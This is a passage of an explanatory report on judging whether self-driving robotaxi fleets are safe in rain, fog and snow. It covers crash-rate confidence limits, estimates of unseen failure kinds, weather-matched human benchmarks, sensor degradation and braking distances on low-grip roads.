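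The 3 ÷ n limit also applies only to the kinds of snow in the record. If the fleet paused in heavy snow, the sum needs to include heavy snow as a separate condition.

Treating 0.67 as exact for mild weather makes little difference. It is based on about 180 crashes, so its upper limit is only about 0.76, and using that instead would raise the overall limit for Minneapolis by less than 0.1. It is less certain that a rate from Phoenix and San Francisco holds on a dry day in Minneapolis, because the streets and traffic differ.

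The cars and software must also stay the same throughout. In the Minneapolis example, the current release accounted for only 100,000 of the fleet's 200,000 snow miles, so its limit in snow is 30 per million rather than 15.

Outsiders can seldom do this calculation for a real fleet because companies' crash reports to the federal regulator lack exposure data such as miles driven, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo point out.

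### Rare events that testing has not yet produced

Limits on the crash rate show how often the cars might fail but not how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used two imaginary cases to explain why this matters in a talk to a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). In both, a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles and tries to fix every fault it finds.

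Suppose a car meets a surprise once per million miles on average, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the developer sees about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of them different. Fixing those removes only about 1% of the kinds, so the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

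A distribution has a "heavy tail" when it contains many rare events that together carry substantial risk. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events and the very large number of ways driving situations can vary.

Koopman's numbers are illustrations, and in 2018 he put a question mark after his slide's description of the real world as heavy-tailed. A heavy tail also does not invalidate the crash limits. A crash counts towards the rate whatever caused it, so Waymo's mild-weather record includes the combined effect of many rare events in the places where it drove. A heavy tail mainly undermines the expectation that a developer can make a car safe by repeatedly driving until something fails and fixing the fault. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that this process may never reach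 acceptable safety.

Events that were rare or absent at the old test sites can also become routine in a new climate. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case for a self-driving car as anything under-represented in its training data, even if it is common in the world. A frozen or flooded road is far outside the training data of a system that has learned only from dry and wet roads. A road that is damp after rain is between dry and wet, and the system might arbitrarily treat it as fully one or the other.

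The gap can also involve things other than the road. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. An engineer who thought of rain only as a problem of grip and visibility would probably not have checked whether the system could detect people in yellow raincoats. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises industry safety standards for their emphasis on reducing risk from specifically identified hazards, since a car without a human driver will also meet hazards nobody listed.

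### Estimating how much is still unseen

The developer would see about 1,000 surprises in either of Koopman's two cases, so they can't tell from the total which case applies, but they can tell from the number of repeats. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, nearly every kind appears several times, whereas if there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the surprises are of a kind that appears only once.

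The Good-Turing estimate uses this difference. It came out of work by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen is approximately:

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of events seen

For Koopman's 100,000 kinds, this is 990 ÷ 1,000, or 99%. For his 100 kinds, it is close to zero.

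An assessor could apply the formula to problems that come up during supervised tests, which are far more frequent than crashes. Suppose a fleet records 40 problems in 50,000 snow miles. In 14 of them the car brakes for a cloud of exhaust, in 11 it loses its position in the lane on packed snow, in 7 its wheels spin at a junction, and in 2 snow blocks a sensor. The other six problems each occur once, such as mistaking a snowman for a pedestrian. Dividing these six by the total of 40 gives an estimate that about 15% of future problems in similar snow would be of a new kind. If problems continue at the same rate, the assessor should expect about six such problems in the fleet's next 50,000 snow miles.

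With only 40 events, the estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the estimator's worst-case average squared error as about 0.62 divided by the number of events. For 40 events, that means a typical error of up to 12 percentage points. The formula also assumes that events are independent, so the estimate would be even less reliable if a single cold morning produced most of the exhaust problems.

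The estimate also depends on how finely the assessor sorts the problems. If the 11 lane-position problems each happened on a different type of street, and the assessor counted each as a separate kind, 17 of the 40 problems would be one-offs and the estimate would rise to 43%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They first sorted the data into 14 activities, such as walking. When they also sorted it by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they had 78 categories, and a larger share of the data fell into poorly covered ones. The assessor should choose the categories before testing begins, ideally so that one engineering change would fix all the problems in a category.

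Pal and colleagues also note that one example may be too few to make a system reliable. They estimate the share of future cases that belong to categories with fewer than a chosen number of examples, such as five. In the snow example, blocked sensors would then count as poorly covered, along with the six problems seen only once.

To decide whether to release a vehicle, a company needs an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and it will want to check that limit repeatedly during testing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a method that stays valid however often the company checks. It works like a gambler who repeatedly bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold. The gambler loses money when a test reveals a new kind of failure and gains a little when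 it doesn't. Large winnings are strong evidence that the chance has fallen below the threshold.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of sessions would produce a new kind of failure. They also prove that no limit set before seeing the data can be useful for every system, because for any given amount of testing, some distributions have such heavy tails that almost everything remains unseen.

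Their method can handle tests whose mix of tasks differs from the mix in service, if the developer knows the difference and it is not too large. It weights each new failure by its task's share of service divided by that task's share of testing. If snow made up 2% of the test miles and will make up 8% of service, a new failure in snow counts four times. Waymo's Phoenix miles include essentially no snow, so the correction would require dividing 8% by roughly zero.

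## Comparing with human drivers in the same weather

In the Minneapolis example, the fleet's upper limit in snow had to fall below 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a human crash rate from cities without snow. But people also crash more often in snow. A fleet with six injury crashes per million snow miles would look dangerous compared with that rate, although it might be safer than human drivers in the same storm. An assessor therefore needs to compare the fleet with human drivers in the same weather.

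### How much more people crash in rain and snow

Stevens, Schreck and colleagues (2019), in *Precipitation and Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes*, used weather radar to check whether rain or snow was falling at the time and place of 125,012 fatal crashes in the United States between 2006 and 2011. They left out crashes in which the police noted alcohol or drugs. Rain or snow was falling during 7.7% of the crashes, but 5.8% of the time at the same places, hours and seasons. A fatal crash was therefore 34% more likely during rain or snow (a relative risk of 1.34). The relative risk was 1.27 in light precipitation and 2.46 in heavy precipitation (more than 7.6 mm an hour).

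These figures combine rain with snow. Crashes on ice after the snow has stopped count as dry-weather crashes, which makes the relative risk look smaller. *Precipitation Effects on Motor Vehicle Crashes*, an analysis of more than 600,000 crashes of all severities in Iowa between 2002 and 2012, separates the types of precipitation. The relative risk was 1.69 overall, but as low as 1.1 for rain and as high as 3.7 for frozen precipitation. A single "bad weather" benchmark would therefore be too high for rain and too low for snow.

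Stevens and colleagues measured risk per hour, whereas a fleet's crash rate is measured per mile. People postpone trips and slow down in storms, so traffic covers fewer miles in each hour. If it covered a fifth fewer in each hour of precipitation, a relative risk of 1.34 per hour would be about 1.7 per mile.

Crash rates per mile can be much higher in snow than in clear weather. *Risk of death in crashes on Ontario's highways* cites a study of American interstates by Khattak and colleagues, who found 0.41 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres in clear weather and 5.86 during snowstorms, about 14 times as many. The ratio is probably much lower for light snow on city streets.

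In the data behind *Does Temperature Modify the Effects of Rain and Snow Precipitation*, snow increased minor crashes more than severe ones. On snowy days below freezing, mild road injuries were about 16% more common than on snowless days above freezing. Severe injuries were 7% more common just below freezing and 1% more common below −5°C, though the 1% increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Lower speeds are a likely reason that severe injuries rose less. Injuries to pedestrians fell by 8% on the coldest snowy days, probably because fewer people were out walking.

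Fatal crashes do not simply follow the pattern for severe injuries. Stevens and colleagues found that precipitation raised the risk of a fatal crash more in winter than in summer, especially in the Northern Rockies and Upper Midwest, and they suggest that snow is the likely cause. Tobin, Reeves and colleagues attribute about 1,000 deaths a year on American roads to winter weather. Qiu and Nixon, in a 2008 review cited in the Ontario study, found that the effect of bad weather on fatal collisions had decreased substantially over four decades. An assessor should therefore use a separate, recent benchmark for each level of severity.

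### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where its cars operate. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles to account for them.

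Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive within each city. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.8. If the robotaxis do 70% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 2), or 4.8. Waymo does this calculation with small map cells instead of two districts.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer). The reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without the correction for unreported crashes.

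Waymo calculates a 95% interval for each crash rate from the Poisson distribution. Its cars had about three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. For a count of three, the interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, or from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Even the upper end is far below the human benchmark of 0.21, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the interval accounts only for chance, and it would be just as narrow if the human drivers had driven in much worse weather than the cars.

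Independent researchers have also found a much lower crash rate for Waymo's cars. For *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives that companies filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Teoh told Claims Journal (2026) that it was fair to say the cars had lower crash rates "in the areas they operate".

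Some of the reduction in injuries is because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to get hurt. Waymo responds that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by a similar amount, and that the airbags in its cars go off whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo argues that using human data from the same places implicitly accounts for many driving conditions. This is reasonable for street layout and local traffic, but it works for weather only if its cars and the human drivers do the same share of their driving in each kind of weather. Waymo says that neither its own data nor the human data include appreciable snow. It also says that it cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because its traffic data are annual averages. These averages also don't show how many miles people drove in rain, so they can't be used to adjust for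 weather.

### How storm pauses distort the comparison

Human crash rates that cover all weather include crashes in storms. If a fleet stops driving during storms, as Waymo did during floods in Atlanta, comparing it with those rates makes it look safer than it is.

Suppose human drivers in a city cover 100 million miles a year, 5 million of them in storms, and have three crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and nine in storms. That makes 285 crashes in ordinary weather and 45 in storms, or 3.3 per million miles overall. Now suppose a robotaxi fleet has the same crash rate as human drivers in ordinary weather but stops for every storm. Its overall rate is 3.0, so it appears about 9% safer than human drivers, but only because it doesn't drive in storms.

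The size of the bias depends on how many extra crashes the storms cause. Had storm miles been no more dangerous than other miles, people would have had 15 crashes in them instead of 45. The 30 extra crashes are 9% of the total of 330. In general:

bias = share of human crashes that happen in storms × (1 − 1 ÷ relative risk per mile in storms)

Here the share of human crashes that happen in storms is 45 ÷ 330, or 13.6%. The relative risk is 3, so the bias is 13.6% × 2/3, or 9%. The bias can never be larger than the share of crashes in storms.

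That share varies widely with place and outcome. Teoh and colleagues found that 4.9% of human crashes in Waymo's cities happened on wet roads. *Adverse weather conditions and fatal motor vehicle crashes in the United States* linked bad weather and its effects on road surfaces to about 16% of road deaths between 1994 and 2012. In *Winter Weather-Related Crashes during the Commute to Work*, winter weather was involved in 19.1% of the 85,781 crashes during the periods studied. The table shows how much safer a fleet would appear if it stopped in all such weather and otherwise drove exactly as well as people. The last row describes a hypothetical city with very harsh winters.

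| Share of human crashes in the weather the fleet avoids | Relative risk 1.5 | Relative risk 3 | Relative risk 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.9% (wet roads in Waymo's cities) | 1.6% | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| 16% (bad weather, US road deaths) | 5.3% | 10.7% | 14.9% |
| 19.1% (winter weather, commuting study) | 6.4% | 12.7% | 17.7% |
| 40% (hypothetical) | 13.3% | 26.7% | 37.1% |

Pausing service during storms cannot explain Waymo's results in mild cities. Even if its cars had never driven on wet roads, removing 4.9% of the human crashes from the benchmark to match would only change the 82% reduction to 81%.

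The bias matters more where winters are harsh and the fleet's advantage is small. Suppose a fleet's true crash rate in ordinary weather is 10% higher than that of human drivers, and the fleet stops operating in winter weather. If 19.1% of human crashes in the area happen in winter weather, and that weather triples the risk of a crash, then the human crash rate in ordinary weather is 0.873 times the all-weather rate. The fleet's crash rate would be 1.10 × 0.873, or 96% of the all-weather human rate. The company could report that its cars crash 4% less than people do, even though they crash 10% more than people do in the same weather.

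The bias can also go the other way. If more people call a robotaxi when it rains or snows and the fleet keeps running, it will drive a larger share of its miles in bad weather than human drivers do. In the city with 330 crashes, a fleet that had the same crash rate as human drivers in every condition but drove 10% of its miles in storms would have 3.6 crashes per million miles and would appear 9% more dangerous than human drivers.

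To avoid either error when the fleet stops for storms, the assessor should leave both storm crashes and storm miles out of the human benchmark. The resulting claim covers only the hours of service, not trips that passengers take through the storm with a human driver because no robotaxi is available.

### Estimating a human crash rate for snow

For a fleet that drives in snow, the assessor needs a human crash rate for snow. Police reports usually record the weather, so counting the crashes is fairly easy, but the number of miles people drove in snow is harder to find.

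Suppose the human benchmark for Minneapolis is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles over the whole year, and 15% of those crashes happen in falling snow. Snow falls in 8% of hours. If people drove as much in snow as at other times, their rate in snow would be 3.77 × 15 ÷ 8, or 7.1 per million miles. If they drove a quarter less, only 6.1% of their miles would be in snow, and the rate would be 9.2. An assessor who doesn't know how much less people drive in snow should use 7.1, because a lower human rate is a stricter test for the cars. With that benchmark, a fleet would need about 424,000 crash-free miles in snow to bring the upper limit on its crash rate down to the human rate, compared with 795,000 using the rate from cities without snow.

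A benchmark from the same weather can also be too lenient. In this example, a fleet that only matched human drivers would have 7.1 injury crashes per million snow miles, more than ten times Waymo's current average of 0.67. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a vehicle safe, because the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. In other research, Waymo compares its system with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. Waymo has no crash rate for real drivers of that kind, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The assessor should report both the fleet's actual crash rate in snow and its ratio to the human rate, and let the city decide whether both are acceptable.

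### Studies that compare the circumstances of crashes

Some researchers do without mileage data by checking whether the share of crashes that happened in rain, at dusk or during a turn is larger or smaller for automated cars than for human drivers.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, matched each of 548 crashes of ADS cars in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or a similar location, on the same type of road, and at a similar time of day and day of the week. The odds that a crash happened in rain were 0.335 times as high for the ADS cars, with a 95% interval from 0.195 to 0.577. Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret this as a lower likelihood of crashing in rain, and suggest that sensors help because radar can detect objects more than 150 metres away in rain or fog.

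Their result does not establish that, because the odds ratio also depends on how much each group drove in rain. Suppose people do 6% of their driving in rain and the ADS cars do 2%, because companies keep them off the road in the heaviest rain. If rain raises the crash risk per mile by the same factor for both, the odds ratio is (2 ÷ 98) ÷ (6 ÷ 94), or 0.32. A fleet could therefore get almost exactly the published result just by driving less in rain.

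In the unmatched data, rain was present in 11% of automated vehicle crashes and 5% of human ones, but nearly half of those automated vehicles had only driver assistance, and their crashes happened in rain much more often than those of ADS cars. Abdel-Aty and Ding also found that the odds that a crash had happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for ADS cars as for human-driven ones, and the odds that it had happened during a turn were about twice as high. Without mileage for those conditions, these ratios do not show that ADS cars crash more often per mile at dawn or dusk or when turning.

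The narratives that Teoh and colleagues read contain very little evidence about rain. Two of Waymo's 64 crashes, or 3.1%, happened on wet roads, compared with 4.9% of human crashes. If Waymo's true share were also 4.9%, a sample of 64 crashes would include two or fewer on wet roads about 38% of the time. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data by road surface and warn against treating the percentages as relative risks.

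Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared autonomous-vehicle crashes from all the companies that report to NHTSA with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Jang used a language model to sort the crash narratives into the federal data's crash types, and repeated the comparison with several definitions of a crash serious enough to report. The main comparison started with 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, from which Jang removed the minor ones. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.19 to 0.56 times the human share), as did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times).

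Jang's study coded lighting, speed limits and junctions but not rain, snow or road surface, so it has no finding about weather. Weather could still have affected the results. Some of the single-vehicle crashes in the national human sample may have been slides on ice in northern states, while the driverless cars operated in places where ice is rare. The study also had few single-vehicle driverless crashes, between 1 and 12 depending on the definition.

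Better mileage data would help more than another analysis of the same crash reports. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require companies to report their miles by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Monthly figures for Denver would separate January miles from July miles, but to compare crash rates in snow, researchers would need hourly mileage for autonomous vehicles and similar hourly traffic counts for human drivers.

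## Finding out how weather changes the vehicle's failure rate

A fleet with few miles in snow has too few crashes there to estimate its crash rate precisely. An assessor can still study the steps needed to avoid a crash, which happen often enough to measure. The sensors have to pick up an object, the software has to recognise it and predict where it will go, and the tyres have to stop or turn the car in time. Weather can make any of these steps fail more often.

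### How weather affects each sensor

Robotaxis such as Waymo's carry three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record the light that reaches them. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does much the same with radio waves and also measures an object's speed from the change in the waves' frequency.

| Weather | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
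| Rain | Drops on the lens, reflections from wet roads, lower contrast | Weak or missing returns | Some loss in heavy rain |
| Fog and dust | Distant objects fade | Weak returns from objects, false ones from droplets or grains | Little effect |
| Falling snow | Flakes hide objects and lower the contrast | False points from flakes, hidden objects | Little effect in light snow |
| Ice or slush on the sensor | Blocks the view | Blocks the pulses | Weakens or blocks the signal |
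| Low sun | Washes out part of the image | Little effect | No effect |

Fog hides distant objects from lidar first. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *ReaLiTy and LADS*, model the strength of a lidar return as:

signal = reflectivity × cos(angle) ÷ distance × e^(−2α × distance)

The angle is the one at which the pulse meets the surface, and α is the share of light that the air removes per metre. The 2 accounts for the light crossing the fog twice. In fog with a visibility of about 150 metres, α is roughly 0.02. An object then returns 37% of its clear-weather signal at 25 metres, 14% at 50 metres and 2% at 100 metres.

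Lidar software usually keeps only the strongest peaks in the returning light. *Fog-FWL*, a 2026 dataset of complete lidar signals, shows that this discards most returns from objects in dense fog, though some of the lost signal may be recoverable. The dataset so far covers only artificial fog and nearby vehicles.

A more basic problem is that ice and slush can block sensors. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) summarises tests of five production cars with driver assistance on an Ohio track in March 2018 and January 2019. The cars, which used cameras and radar, all failed to work properly when testers put ice on the sensors. A modest amount of slush on part of a heated radar sensor could disrupt adaptive cruise control, but light falling snow caused no difficulty.

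Falling rain produced two opposite errors in the same tests. Some cars treated the rain as an object and braked, sometimes very hard. Others stopped detecting the vehicle ahead and sped up. They usually corrected themselves soon afterwards. These were driver assistance systems from before 2020, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current robotaxi would make such errors, but they show which errors to look for.

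Glare depends on where a sensor points. In the simulated scenes of *Adver-City* (Karvat and Givigi, 2024), low sun badly affects the car's front camera, while roadside cameras facing other ways still capture clear images. Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so they can detect much of what the front camera misses.

### Detection models in unfamiliar weather

A detection model finds objects in the sensor data and gives each one a confidence score. Researchers usually grade these models by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. AP is averaged over all the confidence thresholds a developer might choose, and it is higher when a model finds more of the real objects and makes fewer false detections. Studies differ in how closely a detection must match the real object, so AP scores can be compared only within a study.

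In *SPG* (2021), Xu, Zhou and colleagues at Waymo and the University of Southern California trained a lidar model to find vehicles, using data from cities in California and Arizona, with more than 99% of the frames recorded in dry weather. They then tested the model in Kirkland, Washington, a rainy city.

| Test data | Rainy frames | Missing lidar points per frame | Lidar points per vehicle | AP |
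| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California and Arizona | 0.5% | 23,000 | 306 | 56.5 |
| Kirkland, dry | 0% | 25,100 | 304 | 56.0 |
| Kirkland, rainy | 100% | 42,800 | 222 | 34.7 |

The score hardly changed in dry Kirkland but fell by 21.8 points in the rain, which suggests that the weather, rather than the new streets, caused the drop. However, the dry result comes from only about 400 frames, roughly 2% of the 19,730 from Kirkland and about as many as two 20-second recordings contain.

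Part of a drop like this comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. To measure how much this can matter in snow, Anand and colleagues trained the same type of lidar model on different sets of 4,000 frames and tested each version on real snow data from Waterloo, Ontario.

| Training data | AP for cars | AP for pedestrians |
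| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear weather (KITTI, a German dataset) | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| The same German data with simulated snow | 28.4 | 25.8 |
| Half clear German data, half real Canadian snow | 32.6 | 27.4 |
| Half simulated snow, half real Canadian snow | 39.5 | 34.9 |
| Real Canadian snow | 47.9 | 41.6 |

Weather does not explain the whole gap between 6.8 and 47.9, because the German data also came from another country and from a lidar with 64 beams instead of 32. The result applies to a model that has never trained on snow, and Waymo's now has. The result still shows why an assessor should ask what weather the training data included, as well as where the cars have driven.

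To isolate the effect of snow, researchers need recordings from the same streets and the same sensors in snowy and clear weather. In *How Hard is Snow?* (2025), Tang, Sedwards and colleagues matched each of 74 snowy recordings from Waterloo with a clear one by the same vehicle in the same period. They could not closely match 21 snowy recordings, and for most of those they used a clear recording from a similar place, such as another car park.

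Their first results suggest that snow harms detection in two ways. It hides information, which training cannot restore, and it changes how everything looks, which a model can learn to handle from more snowy data. A company that promises to fix poor detection in snow with more training should therefore show how much of the loss comes from the change in appearance.

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that all five lidar models they tested detected cars better in heavier snowfall. They used snowy recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, in which falling snow made up 9% of the lidar points on average and as much as 28%. The falling snow on its own still made detection worse, since filtering it out raised scores by an average of 6.7%. But cars returned more lidar points in the heavier snow, probably because snow had built up on them. A layer of snow makes a car slightly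 larger and scatters light back to the sensor, whereas glossy paint would reflect it away.

Yang and Bos tested only cars, and they leave open whether the effect extends to pedestrians, who don't collect snow the way parked cars do. An assessor who saw only average scores for light and heavy snow could wrongly conclude that heavy snow makes driving easier. When comparing the two, the assessor needs to keep the type of object, its distance and its snow cover roughly constant.

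AP also leaves out how confident the model must be before the car reacts, a threshold every developer has to set. A threshold that suits one condition can work badly in another. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set one for a camera model so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the model missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. Night is a change of light rather than weather, but a single threshold for all weather also missed 25% of objects in fog.

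Lowering the threshold at night brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, more than any car could brake for. Between 11% and 18% of the objects went undetected whatever the threshold. Taylor and colleagues tested a general-purpose model trained on everyday photographs, and they scored it on single images, so a robotaxi should do far better. An assessor can still use the method by asking a company how many objects its system misses and how many false alarms it raises in each weather condition, at the threshold its cars actually use.

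### When snow changes the road

Snow on the ground can cause trouble even when every sensor works perfectly. It hides lane markings and kerbs and, according to Scale AI's *open source dataset for wintry conditions*, lowers the contrast between objects and their surroundings. In the federal track tests, one car could not detect a lane line with even a very small amount of snow on the ground. Wet pavement was much less of a problem, and the cars still found the lines in most runs.

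Robotaxis depend less on visible paint than those cars did, because they can compare lidar points with a detailed stored map to work out where the lane should be. Snow can weaken that method too, because ploughed banks add large shapes that are not on the map and hide mapped kerbs and low walls. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) lists a car's estimate of its own position among the functions that get worse as snow builds up.

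After a heavy snowfall, drivers on a three-lane street often follow two sets of ruts that run across the lane markings. A robotaxi that knows where its painted lane is and stays in it may drive between two streams of traffic, in deeper snow than the other vehicles. A company can test for this on roads it has already mapped well by comparing the robotaxi's path with the paths human drivers take.

### Stopping and turning with less grip

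The friction coefficient, μ, is the greatest braking force the tyres can produce divided by the weight on them. A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow slows at μ × g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Its braking distance from speed v is:

distance = v² ÷ (2 × μ × g)

At 30 mph, v is 13.4 metres per second. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, typical of a good dry road, the car stops in 13.4² ÷ (2 × 0.7 × 9.81), or about 13 metres. With a coefficient of 0.2, typical of packed snow, it needs about 46 metres.

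If full braking starts half a second after an object becomes detectable, a car travelling at 30 mph covers another 6.7 metres before it brakes. The table gives the total stopping distance. The car must detect a stationary object at least this far away to avoid hitting it.

| Speed | μ = 0.7 (dry) | μ = 0.4 (poor wet road) | μ = 0.2 (packed snow) | μ = 0.1 (slick ice) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
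| 15 mph | 7 m | 9 m | 15 m | 26 m |
| 20 mph | 10 m | 15 m | 25 m | 45 m |
| 30 mph | 20 m | 30 m | 53 m | 98 m |
| 45 mph | 40 m | 62 m | 113 m | 216 m |

A car travelling at 30 mph on a dry road can just stop in time if it detects a pedestrian 20 metres away. On packed snow, the same car would still be doing about 25 mph when it reached the pedestrian, even if it braked as hard as it could. To stop in time, it would have to be travelling at less than 18 mph. Snow and fog can also shorten the range at which the car detects things, at the same time as a slippery road lengthens the distance it needs to stop.

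A downhill slope increases the difference in braking distance between dry roads and packed snow. A 5% slope has the same effect on braking as lowering the friction coefficient by 0.05. From 30 mph, that adds 1 metre to the braking distance on a dry road and 15 metres on packed snow.

Cornering uses the same grip as braking. The highest speed at which a car can take a bend of radius r is the square root of μ × g × r. For a tight city corner with a radius of 15 metres, that is about 23 mph on a dry road and 12 mph on packed snow. A car that brakes mid-corner has less grip left for steering.

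All these calculations need a known friction coefficient, but the car can measure it well only by braking, accelerating or turning. Physics Today's *Self-driving cars face a cloudy future* (2019) described a commercial service that updated its information on moisture, snow and ice every 5 to 15 minutes for stretches of road 2 kilometres long. Such a service could miss a patch of black ice, which may be only 20 metres long. A cautious developer would program the car to drive as if grip were poor whenever the temperature and recent weather make ice possible, even though it would often drive more slowly than necessary.

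Crash statistics for human drivers suggest that grip deserves more attention than it gets in research on perception. In federal figures that Karvat and Givigi reproduce, bad weather was the main factor in 44% of crashes that began with a loss of control. For every other type of crash, the share was between 5% and 15%, including 12% for rear-end crashes and 13% for crashes with pedestrians. Karvat and Givigi reasonably left loss-of-control crashes out of their simulated dataset because they wanted to test perception, but a company that relied on datasets like theirs would learn almost nothing about the type of crash that weather affects most.

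### How other road users change

Software that has learned to predict traffic on dry roads will have learned how quickly other cars can stop on them. A car approaching a stop sign at 20 mph needs about 6 metres to brake on a dry road, so it can stop easily from 15 metres away. On packed snow it needs 20 metres, so it will slide into the junction even if its driver brakes hard. A robotaxi that expects the car to stop may pull out in front of it.

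Pedestrians also change their habits. They walk in the road where nobody has cleared the pavement, and they cross at gaps in the snowbanks instead of at the marked crossing. Hoods and umbrellas change pedestrians' outlines and restrict what they see and hear.

False alarms also become more dangerous on a slippery road. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a cloud of exhaust on a dry street, an attentive driver behind can usually stop. On packed snow, that driver needs 46 metres to brake from 30 mph and has probably not left that much. A developer who lowers the detection threshold to avoid missing pedestrians in snow therefore has to weigh that benefit against the risk of rear-end crashes from extra braking, and the best threshold for a dry road may be wrong in winter.

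Good data on these changes are scarce, but supervised test drives can supply some because the cars record everyone around them. An assessor could compare how often the software's predictions of people's positions were wrong by more than a set distance, such as 2 metres after three seconds, in snow and in clear weather on the same streets.

### From missed detections to crashes

A 39% fall in a detection score, like the one in rainy Kirkland, could leave the number of crashes almost unchanged or multiply it several times. The effect depends on which objects the model misses, for how long, and how the rest of the system responds.

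Tracking over time can make up for many missed detections. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and the model misses a pedestrian in 30% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten images is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about 6 in a million. But if the model always detects 70% of pedestrians and never detects the other 30%, perhaps because they wear dark coats against a dark wet street, the miss rate per image is the same and is still 30% after a second of tracking. An assessor should therefore check how far away the car was when it first detected each object reliably, and compare that distance with the stopping distance for the road surface.

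Using several kinds of sensor can also reduce the loss in performance. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested combinations of sensors on K-Radar, a dataset recorded in real rain, fog, sleet and snow. Across all weather, a model with cameras and radar scored 41.5, and adding lidar raised that to 66.4. But even the best model with only lidar and radar fell from 76.8 in normal weather to 53.8 in heavy snow.

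The same model scored 89.7 in fog, well above its score in normal weather. Fog does not help lidar, so the foggy recordings probably contained easier scenes. Differences between scenes might also explain part of the drop in heavy snow.

An extra sensor can reduce performance if the software relies on it while it is blocked. When Park and colleagues added a camera to the lidar and radar model, the score fell from 59.0 to 55.6 in recordings where the camera was completely obscured. They then trained the software to estimate which parts of the image were reliable and ignore the rest, which restored the score to 59.0. In recordings where the camera was partly obscured, this version scored 82.1, compared with 78.4 for the model without a camera.

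In *GSRAIN*, a simulation study from August 2026, Wang, Zhang and Chen added rain to three-dimensional reconstructions of real streets and tested how a camera-based research model drove through them. In one scenario, another vehicle cut in 10 metres ahead while both were travelling at 5 metres per second. The model avoided a collision in clear weather and in rain of 1.2 mm an hour, but collided at 8.5 and 12 mm an hour. In the other scenario, the model approached a stationary car from 40 metres away at 10 metres per second. It avoided a collision in all four conditions, although it braked later in the rain.

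The cut-in result is less dramatic than it looks, because the model came within 0.11 seconds of a collision even in clear weather, and a system with so little margin can fail after a small disturbance. Wang and colleagues also report only one outcome for each combination, which is too few to estimate a crash rate. In their separate tests on still images, two detection models kept a confidence of about 0.85 in a nearby light-coloured car at every rain intensity. For a darker car further away, confidence fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.4. The effect of that drop on safety depends on the confidence threshold for counting a detection and on whether the autonomous vehicle has time to get closer before it must react.

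An assessor can combine these effects by splitting the crash rate into parts:

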